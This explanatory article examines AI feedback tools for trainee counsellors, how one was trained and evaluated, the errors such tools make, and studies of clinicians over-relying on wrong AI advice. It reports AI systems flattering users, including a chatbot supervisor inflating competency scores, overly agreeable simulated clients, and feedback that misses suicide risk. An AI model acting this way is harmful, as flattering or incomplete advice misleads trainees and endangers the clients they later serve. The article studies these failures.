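# Human oversight of AI advice in the training of therapists and counsellors

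## What is AI advice in counsellor training, and who is meant to check it?

AI coaching tools assess a trainee counsellor's typed or spoken replies to a person seeking help, and often suggest a sentence the trainee might have used instead. They run on large language models, software that produces text from patterns in large collections of writing. The trainee may be anyone learning to counsel, from a volunteer on a peer-support line to a doctoral student in clinical psychology. Some of the advice is bad, and in many places where developers hope the tools will be used, no experienced clinician reads it before the trainee does. Developers have therefore proposed safeguards that can work without a clinician. They present the advice as guidance only, rely on the trainee to discard what is wrong, and ask organisations to keep a log that someone can audit later.

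### How counsellors learn, and why feedback is scarce

Counselling students learn much of the work by practising in front of someone who can correct them. *Classroom Integration of AI-Simulated Patients and Automated Feedback in Doctoral Psychotherapy Training* (Converse, Louie and colleagues, 2026) describes how one doctoral programme in California did this before it tried AI. First-year students met every week for ten-minute role-plays, took turns as therapist and patient, and gave each other feedback. In the next course, they recorded replies to short videos of actors playing patients, and an instructor or teaching assistant commented on the replies. Exercises like these are a form of deliberate practice, in which a trainee repeats a skill just beyond their present ability while a coach corrects them and adjusts the task (*Integrating Deliberate Practice Into Group Supervision*).

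Trainees then work with real clients. In the United States, CACREP's *Section 4*, the fieldwork standard of an accrediting body for counselling degrees, requires a practicum of at least 100 hours, 40 of them with clients, followed by a 600-hour internship with at least 240 hours with clients. Throughout, each student has a supervisor, an experienced clinician or instructor who is responsible for the trainee's learning and, in clinical work, for the safety of clients. Students average one hour of supervision a week, individually or with another student, plus an hour and a half in a group of up to twelve. Programmes must also use recordings or live observation, so supervisors don't have to rely only on the student's own account.

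Volunteer peer counsellors, who offer support mainly by listening, often start with far less preparation than psychotherapy students, according to *Using AI To Train Peer Counselors* (2024), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Few specialists are available to supervise them. PAHO's *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions* puts the global median at 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people, with extreme shortages in poorer countries. *Scaling up the task-sharing of psychological therapies*, a study of lay counsellors in rural India, concludes that in-person supervision by specialists is too slow and expensive to expand with the need.

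Even a student with a supervisor gets little comment on any particular sentence, because two and a half hours of supervision a week, most of it shared, is too little to review every session line by line. Da Silva, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists*, a review of 73 sources, that when supervisors rely on trainees' accounts instead, parts of the work go unobserved and trainees may hold things back. Honest accounts are unreliable too, and Lawrence, Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues (2025), in *A Case for Leveraging Generative AI to Expand and Enhance Training*, cite research in which the vast majority of therapists rated their own skills well above average. Live supervision, for instance through an earpiece, avoids relying on trainees' accounts and improves competence, but it requires both a trainee and a supervisor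 for every client.

Human supervision is not a proven gold standard either. da Silva and colleagues cite a recent meta-analysis which found that supervision had only a small, statistically non-significant effect on clients' symptoms. So the fair comparison for a coaching tool is the feedback trainees actually get, which is patchy for most and absent for some volunteers.

The tool adds same-day feedback on every reply. Chaszczewicz, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Feedback Generation with Large Language Models for Empowering Novice Peer Counselors*, built the feedback model that the California programme later used. They first asked senior psychotherapy supervisors, each with more than twenty years' experience, to comment on a transcript as they would for a novice, and then modelled the tool's feedback on theirs. The model classifies each reply as appropriate or not. If a reply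 is not appropriate, the model gives the goal the counsellor should be pursuing at that point, marks the skills that need work, and writes an alternative reply. It can also generate praise. The eight skills it covers are reflections (giving back to clients what they said or felt), validation (acknowledging that a feeling makes sense), empathy, questions, suggestions, self-disclosure, professionalism and structure. Trainers call basic listening skills like these microskills.

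### Four kinds of tool

Coaching software comes in four kinds, and they differ in what the trainee sees and when.

- Simulated clients are language models that play a person seeking help. With Patient-Ψ, one of the systems that Steigerwald, Burghardt and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems in Text-Based Online Counselling*, survey, trainees hold a mock therapy session and try to work out the beliefs behind the client's distress.
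- After-the-fact feedback appears only once the trainee has replied. Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, studied CARE, the California programme's tool, in which students speak with a simulated patient and afterwards read comments on the transcript.
- Live suggestions appear while the trainee is still deciding what to say. HAILEY proposes small changes to make a reply more empathic, and Steigerwald and colleagues report that it raised empathy by 19.6% in a randomised trial with 300 peer supporters from TalkLife, an online support platform.
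- Automatic scoring turns a recorded session into numbers. Lyssn, which *Technology-Based Methods for Training Counseling Skills in Behavioral Health* describes, transcribes the session and rates such things as empathy and the share of questions that were open.

Products mix these. CARE combines a simulated client with feedback after the session, while Steigerwald and colleagues describe a different tool, also called CARE, that makes live suggestions during practice chats. For oversight, the timing of advice probably matters more than its label. A trainee who gets advice after the session can think it over, ask a classmate or save it for the next supervision hour. With a live suggestion, the trainee has seconds to decide while somebody waits for an answer. Scores are only implied advice, but a trainee who sees a low share of open questions will probably ask more of them, whether or not the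 session called for it.

### Who is involved, and what a mistake costs

The parties involved are the developer, which builds the tool; the deployer (a university, clinic, helpline or platform), which puts it into use; the supervisor; the trainee; and the client. Volunteers may have no supervisor. In the California case, a team based largely at Stanford developed CARE, and the doctoral programme deployed it in two consecutive courses between September 2024 and March 2025. Of 29 first-year students, 25 used it. Even though an instructor and teaching assistants ran the courses, students received little human feedback on their AI sessions. Partway through the second course, the assistants began writing comments each week for three randomly chosen students who had completed a session.

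The stakes depend most on who the client is. A simulated client cannot be harmed, and Ryan Louie, one of CARE's developers, described practising with simulated clients to Stanford HAI as a "safe sandbox". Lawrence and colleagues, several of whom work at Google or at ReflexAI, a maker of training simulations, argue on similar grounds that AI for training carries far fewer risks than AI that treats clients. They also cite findings that when clinicians are newly trained in a treatment, their first few clients do less well than later ones, which is a good reason to make early mistakes in simulation.

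That argument applies more to the practice conversation than to the ones that follow. Da Silva and colleagues warn that wrong feedback could reinforce errors in practice. A trainee who has rehearsed a bad habit with simulated clients may then repeat it with a real one. Practice itself can also involve real people. In the first California course, students could upload recordings of role-plays with classmates, though privacy concerns limited how many did.

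With a real client, a live AI suggestion can immediately help or harm that person. Stade, Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare*, give the example of a peer counsellor who has drafted the message "You'll be fine". The tool recommends acknowledging the client's feelings and gives the counsellor the option to rewrite the message before sending it. Stade and colleagues note that a failure in this setting may mean mishandling a risk of suicide. They also worry that busy therapists will fail to check the AI-written material they are supposed to review, especially if they are given more clients because they have AI help.

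### The safeguards as their developers first stated them

Chaszczewicz and colleagues set out their safeguards in a brief ethics statement at the end of their paper. They write that their training method lowers the risk of poor advice but does not remove it, so users should treat the advice "only as potential guidance" and discard it if necessary, "based on trainee judgment". The developers will encourage practitioners to host the system centrally and log what it generates, so that an audit can find problematic behaviour. They also include a consent form that discloses the risks.

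Each measure acts at a different moment. The consent form informs people before they start, and the guidance label is meant to lower their trust in the AI's advice. Trainees then have to filter out bad advice before anyone acts on it, and a later audit is meant to catch what they missed. Chaszczewicz and colleagues propose these safeguards but did not test them, although they did test the quality of the feedback with automatic scores and expert ratings. They also do not name an auditor or specify who would sign the consent form. They mention logging the content that the system generates, but do not say whether the record would also include the client's words and the trainee's decision.

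Under this plan, only the trainee can stop bad advice before it has any effect. But the tool is for novices "with limited or no access to human supervision", who are still learning the judgement the plan depends on. Chaszczewicz and colleagues themselves say in their introduction that peer counsellors without guidance may develop inappropriate ways of helping and be unaware of it.

*First, Do No Harm* (Xu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same worry with examples of novices' replies. In one, a client from a collectivist culture feels guilty about how to weigh family against personal goals, and the novice tells her to put herself first. This sounds empowering but imposes the counsellor's values on her. In another, a client wonders whether people would be better off without her, and the novice assures her that her family loves her. The reply is kind, but it cuts the conversation short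 when the counsellor should be finding out how much danger she is in. Novices who miss such faults in their own replies may well miss them in a tool's, and some will not look for them. In their pilot, Louie and colleagues observed that some doctoral students at first took the AI feedback as authoritative.

One decent reply to this is that judging a sentence is easier than composing it, so a trainee who could not have written a good response may still recognise a bad one. I expect this to hold for crude errors, such as advice to scold the client, but much less for advice that sounds caring. The other decent reply is that a volunteer with no supervisor would otherwise get no feedback at all, so a tool that is usually right may be worth using, provided its errors are not concentrated in cases where a client is at risk. Stanford HAI reports that the developers see classrooms with instructors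 as a promising first setting, but ideally want the tool to serve places with less direct support. In those places, checking the advice would fall almost entirely to the trainee.

### One exchange, followed through the safeguards

An invented case illustrates the difficulty. Paul, a new helpline volunteer, is practising at home in the evening with a simulated client, Denise, who has lost her job and moved in with her sister. "She has enough to deal with," Denise tells him. "Some days I think it would be easier for her if I just wasn't around." Paul answers, "I'm sure she loves having you there. Have you told her how you feel?"

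The tool marks Paul's reply as needing improvement. According to its comment, the goal at this point is to help Denise feel understood, and Paul reassured her too early. It lists validation and reflections as areas to work on and suggests an alternative: "It sounds as if you feel like a burden, and that must be painful. What is one thing you could do this week to make life easier for your sister?"

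The criticism of Paul is fair, and the first half of the alternative is better than what he wrote. The second half assumes that Denise is a burden. Worse, her remark may hint at suicidal thoughts, but Paul doesn't ask what she meant, and the tool's alternative doesn't include that question either. A supervisor would probably have stopped at "wasn't around" and had Paul ask her directly whether she was thinking about suicide.

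Paul sees a label above the advice with an instruction to treat it only as a suggestion, and he believes it. But good advice has the same label, so it doesn't help him judge whether this advice is good. The consent form he signed before his first session included much the same instruction.

Paul then judges the advice himself. He can see that he was too quick to reassure, which makes him more inclined to trust the rest. Like some novices, he may still balk at the question about making life easier for the sister. If so, he drops it and keeps the warmer opening, but still doesn't ask about suicide. Discarding bad parts of the advice doesn't add what is missing from it. To notice the gap, Paul would have to hear the hint in Denise's words, and if he had heard it, he would probably have asked about it in the first place.

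The remaining check is the log, but searching it for alarming words in the tool's output finds nothing here, because the advice is polite and sympathetic. A clinician who reads the advice next to Denise's statement would quickly see the fault, if the log includes her statement and the clinician opens this exchange. If that happens three weeks later, the deployer can have the tool corrected and write to Paul if the log identifies him, but he may have taken his first shifts by then.

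Now suppose that Denise is a real person texting a helpline, and the AI suggests the alternative reply to Paul while she waits. If he sends it, she may conclude that he too thinks she is a burden, and stop texting. The clinician who reviews the log three weeks later finds the same fault, but too late to change what Denise read.

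## How is the advice produced, and how does it go wrong?

The alternative reply that Paul received was fluent and kind, but wrong for Denise. The system that Chaszczewicz and colleagues built shows how a tool can produce such a reply. It is unusually well documented, down to the instructions for the people who prepared its training data. The doctoral students in California later used this system.

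### Learning to comment like a supervisor

Chaszczewicz and colleagues began with four one-hour sessions with senior supervisors, who tended to open with praise and then go through a transcript line by line. When a reply was weak, the supervisors explained what the counsellor should have been trying to do and suggested something better to say. The tool's feedback is based on this approach and has five parts: a yes-or-no verdict on the reply, a goal, the skills to work on, an alternative reply and optional praise. A reply that gets a yes receives no criticism, but praise can accompany either verdict.

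The scheme doesn't record how serious a fault is. A clumsy question and a missed hint of suicide both get a "no". The instructions also called for gentle wording every time ("it might be better to"), so that novices would not feel criticised.

A model needs thousands of examples of such feedback. Chaszczewicz and colleagues took 400 conversations from ESConv, a public collection of typed emotional-support chats between crowd workers with very little training. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, drafted feedback on the helper's replies. Two counsellors, each with more than ten years' experience, corrected the drafts. The final set covers 8,179 replies, of which 42% needed improvement.

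In a preliminary trial, the experts compared feedback that a colleague had written from scratch with feedback that a colleague had corrected from a GPT-4 draft. They preferred the corrected draft for 61% of replies and the feedback written from scratch for 19%. Experience alone did not guarantee good feedback. A third expert, with just as many years in practice, left the project after the other two rated that person's feedback below acceptable.

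The drafts still had faults. The correction guide warned the experts about suggested alternatives that did not match the criticism, praise for the wrong skill, serious mistakes marked as perfect, nitpicking, and comments that relied on something the client said only later. The experts presumably caught many of these, but a plausible draft is easy to approve, and any faults they missed went into the next model's training data.

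That model was Llama-2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Chaszczewicz and colleagues fine-tuned it, meaning they continued its training on the annotated conversations until it produced feedback in the same form. It writes the goal before the alternative so that the explanation guides the suggested sentence. One of the supervisors described using transcripts to show students what their words had led to. The model cannot do this because its input ends with the trainee's reply and never includes the client's answer.

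### How the model scores its own suggestions

Fine-tuning trained the model to imitate decent feedback. Chaszczewicz and colleagues worried more about its worst output, because one harmful piece of advice matters more than many dull ones. Paying experts to rank large numbers of outputs is expensive, so the researchers had the model evaluate its own outputs.

Paul's answer to Denise shows the procedure, with invented numbers. The model writes several complete pieces of feedback on "I'm sure she loves having you there", each with its own alternative. One alternative is "It sounds as if you feel like a burden. What has living there been like?" and another is "I'm certain your sister is happy to help." The program replaces Paul's answer with each alternative in turn and runs the model again as though a trainee had said it, using only the verdict. The model might give the first alternative a 95%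 probability of being appropriate and the second 30%. That probability is the feedback's score, written P(appropriate | conversation so far, *A*) for feedback with the alternative *A*.

The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring pieces of feedback then form a preference pair. Chaszczewicz and colleagues drew such pairs from another 150 conversations and trained the model on them with direct preference optimization. This method adjusts the model's parameters to make the better feedback in each pair more probable and the worse feedback less probable. It measures both changes against the starting model, which keeps the new model from drifting too far. Nobody has to write a correct answer, because the method only requires a judgment of which of two answers is better.

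The model's worst feedback improved more when the team trained it on bad examples as well as good ones. Training only on the model's own best-scoring feedback raised the average score of the worst 1% of its output from 0.28 to 0.38. Training on pairs of good and bad examples raised it to 0.56.

A model judging replies cannot mark down a fault it does not detect. Neither alternative in the example includes a question about whether Denise is thinking about suicide. If the model has not learned to check for that question, it will give the warm reply a high score, and training will produce more replies like it. Generating more alternatives won't help if they all leave the question out, and a reply that includes it may still not be chosen.

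The score also rates only the suggested alternative, not the rest of the feedback, on the assumption that good feedback produces a good alternative. Feedback with misplaced praise can therefore score well if its suggestion is decent. The method also forms a pair only when the model estimates a probability below 50% that the trainee's original reply is appropriate. If the model wrongly approves a poor reply, no pair is formed, so the model can't learn from that mistake through self-scoring.

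For 20 test conversations, the experts compared the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring feedback on the same replies. They preferred the higher-scoring feedback 63% of the time and the lower-scoring feedback 8% of the time, with no preference in the rest. So the score tends to separate better feedback from worse, but comparing two pieces of feedback can't expose a fault that both share.

### Why the published figures are not an error rate

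In the main test, Chaszczewicz and colleagues generated ten pieces of feedback on every counsellor reply in 67 new conversations, 8,090 in all. Self-scoring raised the average score only slightly, from 0.968 to 0.983, because most scores were already high. In the worst 5% the average rose from 0.64 to 0.81, and in the worst 1% from 0.28 to 0.56. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scorer was the fine-tuned model from before the preference training, and the new model had just been trained to get high scores from that same model.

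The experts' ratings are better evidence. On a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), they rated the worst 1% of the earlier model's feedback at 2.61 and the worst 1% of the new model's at 3.16, just above "acceptable". Ratings of "very poor" almost disappeared with the new model.

Experts also read the model's feedback on 20 whole conversations, and for 90% of the conversations they agreed that it would help to train novices, compared with 100% for the feedback that GPT-4 and the experts had written together. The widest gap was in the quality of the suggested alternatives, where the model scored 4.03 and the jointly written feedback scored 4.38. The model's lowest score, 3.68, was for identifying what the counsellor had done well, which is consistent with a training method that includes no check on the praise.

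Neither the 1% nor the 90% measures how much of the advice is bad. Every tool has a worst 1%, however good it is. Here the model's own scores were used to select that 1%, so a harmful suggestion with a high score would not have been among those the experts rated. The 90% is a share of conversations, which contained about a dozen counsellor replies on average, and feedback can be helpful on eleven of those replies and dangerous on the twelfth. The tests also used typed chats between crowd workers, whereas the California students spoke aloud to simulated patients, some of whom talked about suicide.

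At a dozen replies per session, a trainee would receive one piece of feedback from the tool's worst 1% roughly every eight sessions. Converse and colleagues report that students in the second California course reviewed AI feedback on about eight sessions each, so the typical student would have seen one such piece. Experts gave this feedback an average rating of 3.16, which is passable, but some individual pieces may not be.

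Students were less satisfied than the experts. Of the 25 who completed the survey for the second course, 17 ticked unhelpful feedback as a concern. This figure counts students rather than comments, so it isn't an error rate either, and one irritating comment may have been enough for a student to tick the box. The developers had also designed the feedback for novice peer counsellors, but some of these students already had master's degrees and many hours of supervised clinical work. Louie, Orney and colleagues (2025) examined a separate question, whether practice with feedback makes novices more skilled, in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, a randomised study of 94 novice counsellors.

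### Seven kinds of error

Praise for a poor reply is probably the hardest error for trainees to notice, because nothing prompts them to check it. Chaszczewicz and colleagues give an example in which the model called a weak reply generally good. Later work suggests that faults are harder for models to detect than strengths. Louie and colleagues trained smaller models to label counsellors' replies and compared the labels with experts' labels. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. The scores were 0.74 for good use of empathy and 0.39 for empathy that needed improvement, 0.78 and 0.39 for questions, and 0.56 and 0.27 for validation. Bad suggestions were an exception, at 0.68, perhaps because "you should" is easy to spot. The labelling models are separate from the feedback model but learned from largely the same examples.

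The printed example also contains an alternative that repeats the fault. The model stated the right goal for the reply, then suggested a sentence that missed it and made the same errors as the original. In Paul's case, the tool would tell him not to reassure Denise so early, then suggest "I'm certain your sister is glad of your company." One member of the team read the worst 1% and found that the earlier model often just reworded the trainee's sentence. The self-scored model did so less often. Self-scoring is better suited to reducing this error than the other six because it tests the alternative directly.

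A third error comes from judging each reply separately. Converse and colleagues quote a student who felt that the tool treated each response as "separate and apart from the rest". The model receives earlier parts of the conversation, but it assesses only individual replies, not the whole session. If a trainee asks six open questions in a row, each may pass even if the client feels interrogated. Louie and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback cannot assess how a trainee handles confidentiality or repairs a strained relationship with a client. Such repair was a main topic of the second California course, so the tool could not give feedback on much of what the students were there to learn.

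The same students complained that the feedback was repetitive. One said that most of it was about empathising and validating, and that it overlooked other techniques. In the survey, 15 of 25 wished that the criteria varied more from week to week. The training data may be part of the cause. The annotators praised empathy 3,313 times, far more than any other skill, and good suggestions only 259 times. Even if each comment about empathy is correct, students can learn the wrong lesson from a series of them. One student admitted learning to aim for "positive feedback from CARE" instead of thoughtful support for a person.

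Other errors start in the transcript, before the model generates any advice. CARE converts speech to text, and one student reported that the transcript confused the two speakers. When that happens, the tool may criticise the trainee for something the client said. Even an accurate transcript leaves out tone and silence, so it doesn't show a pause that gave the client time to cry.

Inflated scores are a problem for tools that grade. In the doctoral dissertation *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Clinical Supervision of Counselors* (Millman, 2025), a chatbot acting as a licensed clinical supervisor rated published counselling transcripts on a standard competency scale. It consistently gave higher marks than counselling professors did. Doctoral students who compared the two sets of evaluations without knowing their source found the professors' feedback clearer, more practical, more relevant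 and deeper, and preferred the chatbot's only for its balance. The professors may be too strict, but if a programme uses scores that are too generous to decide who is ready to see clients, it will let some trainees through too early.

The most serious error is advice that is unsuitable for a client at risk. In the week on suicide and self-injury, the California students could practise with Katrina, a simulated 24-year-old who hints at suicidal thoughts and plays them down with jokes. The feedback model then assessed the session on its eight skills, which do not include assessing risk. A trainee could reflect Katrina's sadness well, never ask whether she was thinking of killing herself, and still be praised for empathy. Converse and colleagues describe filters for inappropriate content, but these would not detect a missing question. The risk follows from the tool's design, though the published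 accounts give no example of the tool failing a student in this way.

Part of this gap looks fixable. Da Silva and colleagues describe software that detects whether a crisis counsellor assessed the risk of suicide during a call. They point out that detecting an assessment is different from judging whether it was adequate. Still, a coaching tool that only warned "you did not ask about suicide" would have helped Paul more than the advice he got.

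### Error figures from other tools

*Evaluation of an AI-Based Chatbot Providing Real-Time Feedback in Communication Training* (Herschbach, Festl-Wietek and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest count of errors, though for a tool with an easier task. In the study, 28 physicians in Germany each held two typed conversations with simulated patients, one with depression and one with panic disorder. After each message, a version of GPT-4o named the communication techniques the physician had just used, such as an open question or a summary. An expert then checked all 1,108 pieces of feedback.

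The feedback was at least partly correct in 85.38% of cases. It was completely correct in 79.06% and partly correct in 6.32%, meaning that the tool got at least one of several techniques right. In 7.31% of cases it named a technique that the physician had not used, in 6.32% it missed one, and in 1% it did both. So about one piece of feedback in five contained some mistake. Da Silva and colleagues, commenting on this study, distinguish partly correct feedback from consistently correct guidance.

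Performance also varied widely between techniques. The expert found false alarms in 88 of 277 cases involving open questions, and missed instances in 30 of 79 cases involving empathy. The developers had deliberately accepted a somewhat high rate of false alarms because they thought a wrong label might encourage physicians to reflect on what they had said. That may work for experienced doctors, but a novice who is told that a closed question was open might learn the wrong definition.

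Only one expert checked the feedback, and that person knew it came from AI. A second expert could have changed the result noticeably. When two experts labelled a set of practice chats for the same project, their agreement was only moderate at first, with a kappa of 0.43 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). After discussing their differences, they reached 0.69. A tool for identifying microskills in psychotherapy transcripts, reviewed by da Silva and colleagues, also reached a kappa of 0.69 against human ratings.

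Writing a better reply has no clear right answer, unlike naming a technique. Chaszczewicz and colleagues found that experienced counsellors commented on the same conversation in different ways but still rated each other's comments highly. A single error rate for advice would therefore depend heavily on who was judging. A programme could more usefully count specific failures that nearly all clinicians would recognise, such as praising a reply that ignored a hint of suicide.

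### Do newer models give better feedback?

Llama-2 dates from 2023, and the feedback system from 2024. The California programme still used it in the courses that ran until March 2025, although the simulated patients in the second course ran on a newer OpenAI model. One reason to keep the old model was that the team could run it on servers it controlled, without sending transcripts to a commercial provider for feedback. A current model would probably write more varied and fluent advice, but its judgements would not necessarily be closer to a supervisor's.

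Riachi, Kamber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Accessible Psychotherapy Training Using AI-Driven Interactive Patient Avatars*, tested this for acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which helps people make room for painful thoughts and act on their values. In their system, a trainee talks to an animated patient while a language model scores each turn on 25 items. Some items describe behaviour that fits ACT, and others describe behaviour that does not, such as lecturing. Subtracting the second group's scores from the first's gives a balance score between about −36 and +36. If this falls below zero, the tool pauses the session, explains the problem and lets the trainee try again.

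To choose a scoring model, they had six models rate transcripts of 49 therapy sessions that a human ACT supervisor had already rated. The table gives the average distance between each model's balance score and the supervisor's, and the rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the sessions in the same order as the supervisor and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Model | Average error in balance score | Rank correlation |
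|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.12 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 7.78 | 0.61 |
| Grok 4 | 9.23 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.68 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.12 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.01 | 0.53 |

GPT-4o mini, the smallest model and one of the oldest, came closest to the supervisor's ratings, while three much newer models missed by 20 points or more. The newer models ordered the sessions about as well as GPT-4o mini did, so they seem to have used the scale differently, and their larger errors don't show that they understand therapy less well. A developer could probably correct much of the difference by calibrating them against human ratings. The comparison rests on one supervisor, and all six models have since had successors. A developer who switches to a newer model has to test it again, because its advice may be less well calibrated than the old model's.

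Even the best result is less reassuring for live feedback, because GPT-4o mini's average error was 12.76 when it had only the first five therapist turns. Part of that error is unavoidable, since its ratings were compared with the supervisor's ratings of whole sessions, and sessions change as they go on. But trainees see a verdict on each turn, and the supervisor did not rate single turns, so the study does not establish how accurate those verdicts are. With a cut-off at zero, an error of that size could easily lead the system to stop a trainee for a reasonable reply. The two psychologists who tried the system similarly found its feedback too narrow when they were still preparing for an intervention.

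The simulated client, like the feedback, can be too flattering. The same two psychologists thought the animated patient was sometimes too cooperative, and da Silva and colleagues report that users of other simulations also met overly agreeable clients. A client who warms to every clumsy reply misleads the trainee about how well the replies work, and the client's warmth feels more convincing than a score. If the feedback is also positive, the trainee has no reason to doubt it or the client's reaction.

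Cultural bias is harder to see in a single session. da Silva and colleagues cite a study of four language models that found racial differences in their psychiatric recommendations for otherwise comparable cases. The study did not examine feedback to trainees, but coaching tools run on the same kind of model and may well have the same problem. The system by Chaszczewicz and colleagues has an even narrower base, because both annotators who decided what counted as a good reply worked in the United States. A deployer can use the psychiatric study's method by giving the tool the same exchange several times, changing only the client's background, and checking whether the advice changes. Some changes may be right. If Denise came from a family in which adult sisters usually live together, a good supervisor might ask her different questions about the move, but would still ask about suicide.

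## Can trainees recognise bad advice?

AI advice that overlooks a hint of suicide does little harm if the trainee notices the omission, but hardly anyone has tested whether trainee counsellors do. Researchers have studied doctors much more closely. They either planted wrong AI advice in a set of cases or let the AI make its own mistakes, then counted how often the doctors followed the wrong advice.

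### How to measure whether advice misled someone

If a trainee reads an AI suggestion and then writes a poor reply, the suggestion may have misled them, or they may have been about to write something poor anyway. Researchers can only tell which if they know what the trainee thought beforehand. Most experiments on AI advice therefore have people answer alone, look at the advice, and answer again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, defined two rates based on these before-and-after answers.

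Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right:

RAIR = cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong:

RSR = cases in which the person kept their own right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

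RAIR and RSR should both be as close to 100% as possible. They need to be read together, because someone who copies the AI every time has a RAIR of 100% but an RSR of 0%, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. A low RSR is a sign of over-reliance (accepting wrong advice), and a low RAIR is a sign of under-reliance (discarding good advice).

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people tell right AI advice from wrong. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, but accuracy can't show whether people judged the advice or just happened to agree with it. Only ten reported how often people switched from a wrong answer to right AI advice (relative AI reliance, or RAIR), and only nine reported how often people kept a right answer when the AI advice was wrong (relative self-reliance, or RSR). Trust ratings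 can't show whether people judged the advice either, because people may trust a system simply because it agrees with them.

### What doctors did with wrong answers

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate both rates. The participants were 46 physicians in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each first answer, they saw the answer from an AI system called CORA, along with the guideline or textbook passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

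Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with CORA. The table sorts the 736 decisions by who was right at the start. Some counts come from subtracting one published figure from another.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
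| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All decisions | | 736 | 608 |

Physicians who started with a wrong answer and received correct advice switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 decisions (RAIR, 64.3%). Those who started with the right answer and received wrong advice kept their answer in 31 of 48 decisions (RSR, 64.6%). In the other 17, they gave up the right answer for a wrong one. These are the dangerous cases, because a real patient would have been better off if the physician had never consulted the AI. They make up more than a third of the 48 decisions in which this could have happened, but only 2% of all 736, so the average hides them because it also includes the 110 corrections.

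Copying CORA would even have raised the physicians' average accuracy. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, so a physician who adopted all its answers would have scored about 87.5%, five points more than the physicians did, but would have had an RSR of zero. Physicians who always knew whether to believe CORA or themselves would have scored 94%.

For someone like Paul, the row in which both were wrong may matter most. The physician didn't reach the right answer in any of its 44 decisions. RAIR and RSR leave these decisions out because neither the person nor the AI had a right answer to keep or adopt. Paul was in this position with Denise, since neither he nor the tool's alternative reply asked about suicide.

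When CORA was wrong, the physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they judged that no cited passage supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if they judged that at least one did. Apparent support helped when CORA was right, with a RAIR of 76.9% compared with 34% when no passage seemed to support the answer. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that settles the question.

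The fall from 92% to 34.8% is based on only 48 decisions, and the physicians themselves decided which citations were supportive. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely both to find a passage convincing and to change their answer. The study invitation also didn't mention that CORA was sometimes wrong, whereas Chaszczewicz and colleagues want trainees to know that the advice can be wrong.

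CARE cites no textbooks, but it explains what the trainee should have been trying to do, and an explanation can make a bad suggestion look well founded. Paul came to trust the flawed suggestion because of a fair criticism. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment from November 2026, participants overrode wrong AI advice in 40.0% of cases without an explanation and 37.7% with one. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so the explanations did not measurably help people catch errors.

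### What experience and training change

Most of these physicians were specialists answering questions about their own field. Trainees know less, and a mammography experiment suggests how much that could matter. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the experiment, published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, in which 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into the standard breast imaging categories. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. They made the first ten right, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

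| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still erred on more than half of the images. When the suggestions were right, all three experience groups scored almost the same. Supervisors who observe trainees only when the tool gives good advice will therefore learn little about which of them could catch an error.

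These effect sizes won't carry over to ordinary practice. Sánchez notes that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment does show that even experts can be misled by bad advice, and that experience helps.

An AI can also mislead by leaving something out. Sánchez describes a smaller study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, the typical reader found 71% when working alone and 39% when working with the AI. The readers seem to have been reassured by the absence of a mark. A trainee may be similarly reassured by feedback that comments on empathy and validation but doesn't mention risk.

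The obvious remedy is to teach people how AI goes wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of physicians who had already taken a course in AI literacy. According to NEJM Clinician, there were 44 physicians and the course lasted 20 hours. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. For one group, the researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions on three of the cases, and that group's diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse. In the newsletter AI-Rx, Patel gives the average scores as 73.3% with the planted errors and 84.9% without them.

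Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the result can't show how untrained physicians would have done, and they might have done much worse. But the errors still got past these physicians, who had more instruction about AI than most volunteer counsellors are likely to get and were free to ignore the advice or never ask for it.

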